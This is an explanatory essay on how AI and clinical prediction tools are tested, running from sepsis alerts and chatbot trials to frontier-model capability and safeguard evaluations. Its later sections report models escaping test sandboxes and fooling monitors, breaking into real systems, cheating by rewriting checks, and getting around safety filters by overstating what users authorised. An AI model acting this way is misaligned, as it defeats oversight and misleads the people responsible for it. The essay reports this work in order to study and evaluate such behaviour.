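Epic trained its second version, released in 2022, on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust the model to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan's. It beat the first version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This time the results supported the company's claim, which was an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

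Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the predictive value was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but Oregon Health & Science University had the highest predictive value because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

The score at which the model caught 60% of cases also differed between sites, at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The model cannot reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out.

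Even these results may overstate how well the model performs. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not design the study to test whether the model reduced deaths.

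According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic's other prediction tools have a mixed record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies. The company's score for patients at risk of deteriorating did about as well as Epic reported (0.79 in the outside studies against Epic's 0.80). Its index of patients near the end of life did worse than Epic reported (0.76 against 0.89), as did its prediction of missed appointments (0.62 against 0.77).

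### How the United States reviews medical AI before sale

Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Software needs that review only if the law treats it as a medical device and it is risky enough.

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, nearly all of them through a process called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. For example, a company with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans can compare it with an earlier product that does the same. It can often use stored scans and may not need a clinical trial.

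If no similar device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a "De Novo" request, and later products can use the new device as their point of comparison. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

Clearance is faster and cheaper than a trial, and a developer may replace the version of the software being tested before a trial finishes. But similarity to an older product is weak evidence of benefit if nobody showed that the older product helped patients. Accuracy on stored scans also does not show how doctors will use the results.

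Device manufacturers normally need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software they want to retrain often. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. The manufacturer runs the tests itself and can then make those changes without asking the FDA again. It has to go back to the FDA for any change outside the plan.

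A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise health professionals from FDA review, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly and said that alerts about urgent conditions such as sepsis generally fell outside it. The agency's January 2026 revision was more permissive in some respects. For instance, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

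The rules also depend on how the maker intends the product to be used, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become a medical device just because people ask it about headaches.

### Chatbots that know more than their users learn

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people with medical questions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally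 use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often and named a relevant condition more often.

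The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Users then had to recognise which suggestions were right. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

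Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics as the scenarios were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Simulated patients, played by a language model, were also a poor substitute for the participants, because they got better results and their results varied less.

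All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the participants were acting out symptoms rather than feeling them. A newer model might ask better questions and get more information from its users, but its developer could not show this with an exam score or by testing the model alone. Without a control group, the chatbots would have looked useful, because participants chose the best of the five responses 43% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

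### Developers who thought they were faster

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the evaluator METR in which 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

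That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and newer evidence points the other way. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 and that its figures understate the gain.

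The experiment had become difficult to run because developers had grown reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

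*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later METR pilot published in November, used a design that avoids some of these problems. Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models chosen at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody could avoid the task, but since both groups used AI, the pilot measured the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the benefit of using AI at all.

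Surveying people is easier than running a trial, but the first trial showed that their answers can be far wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

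Speed may not be the right measure. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code than others, but did not release as much new software. If someone still has to review and test the extra code, a company could double its code output but get far less than double the benefit.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

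Trials with people are slow, so developers mostly compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is useful to the extent that it has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A medical licensing exam may be a valid measure of medical knowledge, but it is a poor measure of how well a chatbot can help a worried person who leaves out half of their symptoms.

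In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They asked what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% came with any evidence of validity, and 16% used statistics to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance.

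The review uses the example of GSM8K, a popular set of short school maths word problems that its creators presented as a way to test reasoning. A model's score is the share of its final answers that are exactly right. But a model can reason soundly and still fail a problem because it misread the question or made an arithmetic error. It can also get the right answer because it saw a similar problem in training. The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that claims about general logical reasoning need more support.

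The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Some benchmarks borrow problems from AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on them would not show that a model can handle large, awkward numbers. Thirty-nine percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain.

The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But a gap remains between models' performance on benchmarks and at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard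 Epoch sets for its employees.

### What a convincing test needs

To test whether a sepsis tool works, a hospital must first state the tool's purpose specifically enough that the tool could clearly fail to achieve it. One such purpose is getting antibiotics to patients sooner than staff do without the tool. "Predicting sepsis" is too vague, since Epic's first model was quite good at predicting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

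The hospital also needs a comparison group. It could turn on the alerts in randomly chosen wards and keep the scores hidden in the others. Comparing the same wards before and after would be easier, but the hospital might have hired more nurses in the meantime. Researchers use the same kind of randomised comparison to test whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology.

The test should involve ordinary staff on ordinary shifts, with as many false alarms as they would get in normal use. A fairly inaccurate tool might still help if a nurse can check each alarm in a minute, but even a more accurate one might achieve nothing if nurses have learned to ignore it.

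The best outcome to measure is the one patients care about, but it can be the hardest to study. In the 2026 study, about 7.2% of Michigan's sepsis patients died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6.2%, a trial would need nearly 10,000 sepsis patients in each group, which would take Michigan about five years. A hospital could get an answer sooner by measuring time to antibiotics, as long as it also counted the patients who received antibiotics they didn't need.

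A comparison group is easiest to find before people depend on the product. Once a product is popular enough that many people want to know whether it works, those best placed to test it may no longer be willing to do without it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts. The developers in METR's study did not want to return to working without AI.

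## Testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities and behaviour

A developer has to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, by using substitutes like harmless laboratory work or simulated computer networks and inferring the danger from the results. A hospital can judge a sepsis tool by what happens to its patients, but a developer can't ask volunteers to try making a weapon or wait to see whether someone does.

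The developer first describes a way the model could lead to harm and chooses tasks that stand in for it. Next it tries to get the model's best performance on those tasks and compares the result with a capability threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer tests the model's safeguards. Finally it decides whether to release the model, and to whom.

Most of these steps test ability, which is what a model can do when someone wants it to. Ability matters most for misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention. Tendency is what a model does unprompted or when it has an incentive to misbehave, such as when cheating would be easier than doing the task. A model that is highly skilled at hacking may attack only when a user asks, while a less skilled model may take any shortcut it finds.

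### From a route to harm to a set of tasks

The first step is to build a threat model from experts' knowledge of how people cause harm. The threat model describes who might do the harm, what they would need and which of those things the AI could supply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, each based on a threat model. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

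The main risk at this stage is leaving something out. If the experts assume attackers work alone, nobody will test how well the model could organise a group.

The second step is to turn the threat model into tasks with a scoring rule. To test for CB-1, a developer might compare beginners who have the model with beginners who don't. To test for CB-2, the developer needs experts, because a beginner can't tell how close the model comes to replacing an expert. Frontier models already beat experts on some written tests of laboratory methods, but those tests, like the quiz about microbes, can have poor construct validity.

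### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the study's funders. The researchers consulted it on parts of the design, but it had no authority over the design.

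For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory without instruction. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

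Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The work was much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues split the work into smaller steps and tracked 22 of them. On 21 of these, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore makes a huge benefit to novices unlikely, but a moderate one is still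 possible.

The novices often failed to get good help. The models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it. Participants in the medical chatbot trial had similar trouble.

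The trial used models from mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The result therefore reflects what those models could do for beginners, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as an estimate of worst-case risk. A real project would be harder because it would require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do, but a determined person might get more out of the models.

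In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. That doesn't contradict the trial, because Mythos 5.1 is a year newer and "meaningful" help could be less than a doubling. Repeating the trial with current models would give better evidence about CB-1 than the old trial does, but it would be slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the original eight-week trial, and the paper came out six months after it ended.

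### Getting a model's best performance

In the third step, elicitation, testers try to get a version of the model to show its full ability. They write better instructions, give it tools such as a web browser, allow it more time or train it further on similar tasks. They then estimate what a capable user could achieve with the model. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because testers may overlook a tool that would let a user succeed at a task the model failed in testing.

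A refusal can also look like a lack of ability. To prevent this, developers test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which Anthropic describes as having no safeguards. Testers with access only to the public product may not be able to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it.

Tests of an early version can understate what the final model can do. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and later found the final version substantially more capable.

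Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten attempts. The 65% figure is relevant for someone hunting for a flaw in a program on their own computer, because they can keep trying. It would overstate the risk from an attack in which the first failure alerts the victim.

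Stronger elicitation can make a test less realistic. If the threat model is about beginners, the test should take their clumsy use of the model into account. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models, and those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. An expert's instructions would probably have produced better answers, but few beginners would have got those answers.

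### Tests of hacking ability

In cybersecurity, the stand-in tasks can closely resemble real attacks. The UK institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with the kinds of weaknesses that real ones have, such as outdated software and reused passwords. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

*How good is Mythos?* examines the results from this range. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic estimated that the work would take a human expert more than ten hours. But the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already come very close. The progress looks gradual when measured in steps, but counting only completed attacks makes it look like a jump. Hong and colleagues' count of completed tasks had the opposite effect, hiding most of the progress that people had made.

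Some increases in ability appear sudden. Anthropic reports results from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only those from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside the barrier that V8 puts around such code, and escaping it was harder still. Anthropic ran the test on its own models but gave the full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who checked them. An outsider needs far fewer resources to check transcripts than to repeat the whole test.

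The UK institute's latest findings concern whether models can evade oversight. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests in which models were told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. Recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Because the models were told to escape, the results are evidence of ability but don't show that they would try to escape on their own.

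Such tests can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions.

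Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which it found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The incidents show that the models could break into real systems. They are harder to interpret as evidence of what the models tend to do, because the models had been told in their instructions that nothing they attacked was real.

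### Capability thresholds

In the fourth step, the developer judges from the test results whether the model has reached the threshold. Developers set their own thresholds and can revise them. In August 2026, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, one for new biological and chemical weapons and one for the automation of AI research.

Many thresholds are descriptions rather than scores, and no test has a pass mark for "functionally replacing" an expert, so developers rely heavily on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating a whole investigation, but modest differences can add up over successive models until a new one is far more capable than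 the last one assessed from scratch. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it considered its CB-2 judgement much less clear than those for earlier models.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but he wants the company to say what result would have crossed the biology threshold.

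A numerical threshold would help, but people could still disagree about how to measure it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. In September it said its internal measures did not show such a doubling. In November METR, which had seen much more of the company's internal information than in its usual tests, estimated that AI was speeding up research there by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz believes the company should have declared the threshold crossed. With an estimate so close to 2, the answer depends on what counts as research progress and how much of it is credited to AI.

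A developer can also discount a worrying result because it doubts the test. In an evaluation of how well models run covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough to distinguish between strong models and the people being influenced were simulated.

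Both objections are reasonable, but they also applied before the test, and a company that raises them only after a bad result can explain away almost any finding. Hong and colleagues guarded against this by registering their main measure before the trial began. A developer could similarly publish, before testing a model, which results it would count as crossing the threshold.

### Testing the safeguards

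If a model has reached a threshold, the developer next tests the product with its safeguards on. Testers send it harmful requests, including disguised ones, and harmless requests on related subjects. They measure the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless ones that the safeguards block. Both error rates matter because a filter that blocked every question about biology would let no harmful ones through but would make the product useless to biologists.

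Developers often publish a third figure, the total number of blocked requests, which is much less informative. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Suppose a filter had been blocking 10,000 requests a day, 20 of them malicious. After an 85% cut, the total would be 1,500 whether the filter still blocked all 20 malicious requests or only three. As with sepsis alerts, the cases that matter are so rare that harmless ones make up most of the count. To learn whether the filter still works, the developer has to send it harmful requests and see how many get through.

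AI systems can have several layers of safeguards, so testers need to know which ones are active. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra filters it applies in public use. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work but refused malicious requests least often. These results reflect the model's own training, and the filters might block many of the malicious requests it accepted.

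The biggest weakness of this step is that testers may fail to get past the safeguards only because they lack skill or didn't try hard enough. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" weakness in the safeguards of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but how reassuring that is depends on who tried and for how long, and many more people will try after release. Anthropic partly allowed for this by setting both models' cybersecurity filters to block more than seemed necessary, which means they also block some harmless work.

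### What models do under temptation

Testing what a model tends to do requires a different approach from testing what it can do. The tester gives the model an ordinary task, leaves an opportunity to cheat and watches. An agent asked to fix a broken program might rewrite the checks so that the program passes. If the tester had told the model to win by any means, its cheating would be evidence of how it follows instructions rather than of a tendency to cheat.

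The security startup Gray Swan measured this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which covers 25 scenarios. These are the cheating rates for five of the models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

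These differences are far larger than those between leading models on most tests of ability. A developer's reputation is also a poor guide to how often its models cheat, since Google made both a model that cheated in one run in twelve and one that cheated in most runs. Even a low rate can matter at scale, since Astra would cheat in about 8,000 of a million tasks like these. But the rates depend on the scenarios, and everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat or less obvious ones.

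A developer can also look for bad behaviour in real use. Monitoring of internal use at Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. That figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's, because most ordinary requests give a model no reason to break a rule. Monitoring shows how a model behaves in realistic conditions, but it can only count what the monitors notice, and it comes too late to prevent harm during internal use.

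A model that often tries to get around restrictions may do little damage if it is bad at doing so. The same tendency is more dangerous in a more capable model, so a developer can't assume that a rate of attempts it accepted in an old model is acceptable in a new one.

### Whether results have held back a release

In the last step, the developer uses all of this evidence to decide whether to release the model to everyone, release it to some people, wait, or keep it private. The assessment is often debatable, and waiting costs the developer money.

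Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer restricting a model because of its measured abilities. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer at first withheld entirely from the public. Anthropic had specific evidence that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and it wanted to give defenders time to fix them. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 out of general caution, and that model turned out to be harmless.

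By June, Anthropic had released two versions of a successor model, Fable 5 for the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 for a small group with looser ones. It has used the same arrangement for each new model in the series. Test results have therefore affected who gets the models' full abilities and what safeguards everyone else gets, but since Mythos Preview they have not kept the underlying model off the market. That may be the right outcome if the safeguards work, but public release now depends on tests of those safeguards, and a reassuring result from such tests is especially hard to interpret.

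### The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

In biology, the main question was whether the model had reached CB-2. In one exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on a research problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders of their reports estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

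These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about the same question. A control group would have provided a better comparison.

The quality of the reports, however, suggested that the model was below the CB-2 threshold. No report from this or any earlier round had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. These weaknesses matter a great deal for CB-2, because an expert's judgement about which ideas will work is much of what the model would have to replace. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees.

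Weak elicitation may have lowered the scores. The teams reported serious practical problems, some of which came from the software around the model. Better software might have improved the reports, but outsiders cannot tell by how much from the published scores.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could find 1,829 flaws that other people had already discovered and published. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 flaws and Opus 5.5 missed about 340, a drop of more than 40%. The number found rose by only 10%, but misses become a better guide to progress as a score nears 100%. An engineer at Mozilla, which works with Anthropic to secure the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2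 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in finding flaws there.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2's behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec. Nearly all of the improvement since Mythos 5 had already appeared in Opus 5.5 in September. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to mention that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to predict from these results how it will behave in real use.

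The safeguards also block fewer requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 overall, about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology. When it blocks a request in either field, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks helps legitimate users, but it can't confirm that claim.

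Outside organisations examined parts of the release. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. It relied mainly on a test of how well the model could speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version for misaligned behaviour. A security firm that Anthropic did not name reported that every other frontier model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found.

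Mowshowitz accepts the biology decision but doubts that Anthropic's method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Each model does somewhat better than the last and fails in familiar ways, and the company concludes that the new model is still below the threshold. He argues that someone will eventually work out how to overcome those failures.

Pre-release tests can detect some jumps in ability. Anthropic noticed what it called a "striking leap" in Mythos Preview's benchmark scores while it could still restrict access, because it had suitable tests and the model already had the new ability when it ran them. Mowshowitz worries about a jump that is harder to detect, because it could come from a new way of using a model that is already on sale. For example, a user might pair Mythos 5.2 with software that filters out its impractical ideas, leaving an expert with only the good ones. Anthropic could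 look for such changes by repeating the biology exercise every few months with the best tools then available, but other people would already have the same tools.

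## What a limited number of tests can prove

A test with no failures can be weak evidence of safety for a product that millions of people will use. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 requests and it never gives dangerous advice. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in every 2,000 requests, on average, would still pass this test 61% of the time.

### The highest failure rate a clean test allows

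Let p be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, testers usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

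p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is roughly 3/n. For 1,000 trials, p is about 0.3%.

The 0.3% figure is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.3% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's failure rate is below 0.3%.

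At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. The developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. One failure in the original 1,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

### Why repeated runs count for less

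A tester with 25 scenarios, the number in Gray Swan's tracker of cheating, could get 1,000 runs by running each one 40 times. But if a model never cheats in the first 39 runs of a scenario, the fortieth adds little information, because the scenario may not be the kind that prompts the model to cheat.

The correlation between runs of the same scenario, ρ (rho), measures how alike their results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With n runs in total and m runs per scenario, the effective sample size is

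n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs carry as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.5), or about 49 independent runs. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6% instead of 0.3%. Running each scenario 400 times would take ten times as many runs and raise the effective sample only to 50. Writing more scenarios would help much more, since 500 scenarios with two runs each would give an effective sample of 667. Repeated runs count as independent only if the tester doesn't want to generalise beyond the 25 scenarios.

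*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors, the social sciences' standard correction for this problem, to language-model testing. The method uses the scores to estimate how much related questions overlap. One example is MGSM, a benchmark of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, but the corrected figure was 1.62, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

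The correction does not help when a model never fails, because every score is the same and the estimated error is zero with or without clustering. The data also contain no information about ρ, so the tester has to assume a value, perhaps one estimated from earlier models that did fail.

In 2024, Miller found that scores on question-and-answer benchmarks usually came without error bars. Correcting error bars for clusters of related questions does not appear to have become a standard requirement since then. A checklist for machine-learning papers, reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), asks for error bars and the assumptions behind them, but its guidance on them does not mention related questions. The request for error bars predates Miller's paper, since *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reprinted nearly the same wording a month earlier.

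Establishing a small difference between models also takes many tests. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, for example, the rates were 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. A tester would need about 120,000 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one, which is more precise if the same questions tend to be hard for both.

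### How far a self-driving car must drive

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem before makers of chatbots did. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles of test driving it would take to show that the cars were reliable, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove itself about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

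Less serious events need far fewer miles because they are more common, as Kalra and Paddock calculated:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

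The last row allows for some failures and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To detect it in the death rate, the 100 cars would need to drive for about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test driving before release. They recommended simulations and other methods, followed by pilot studies on real roads and by rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

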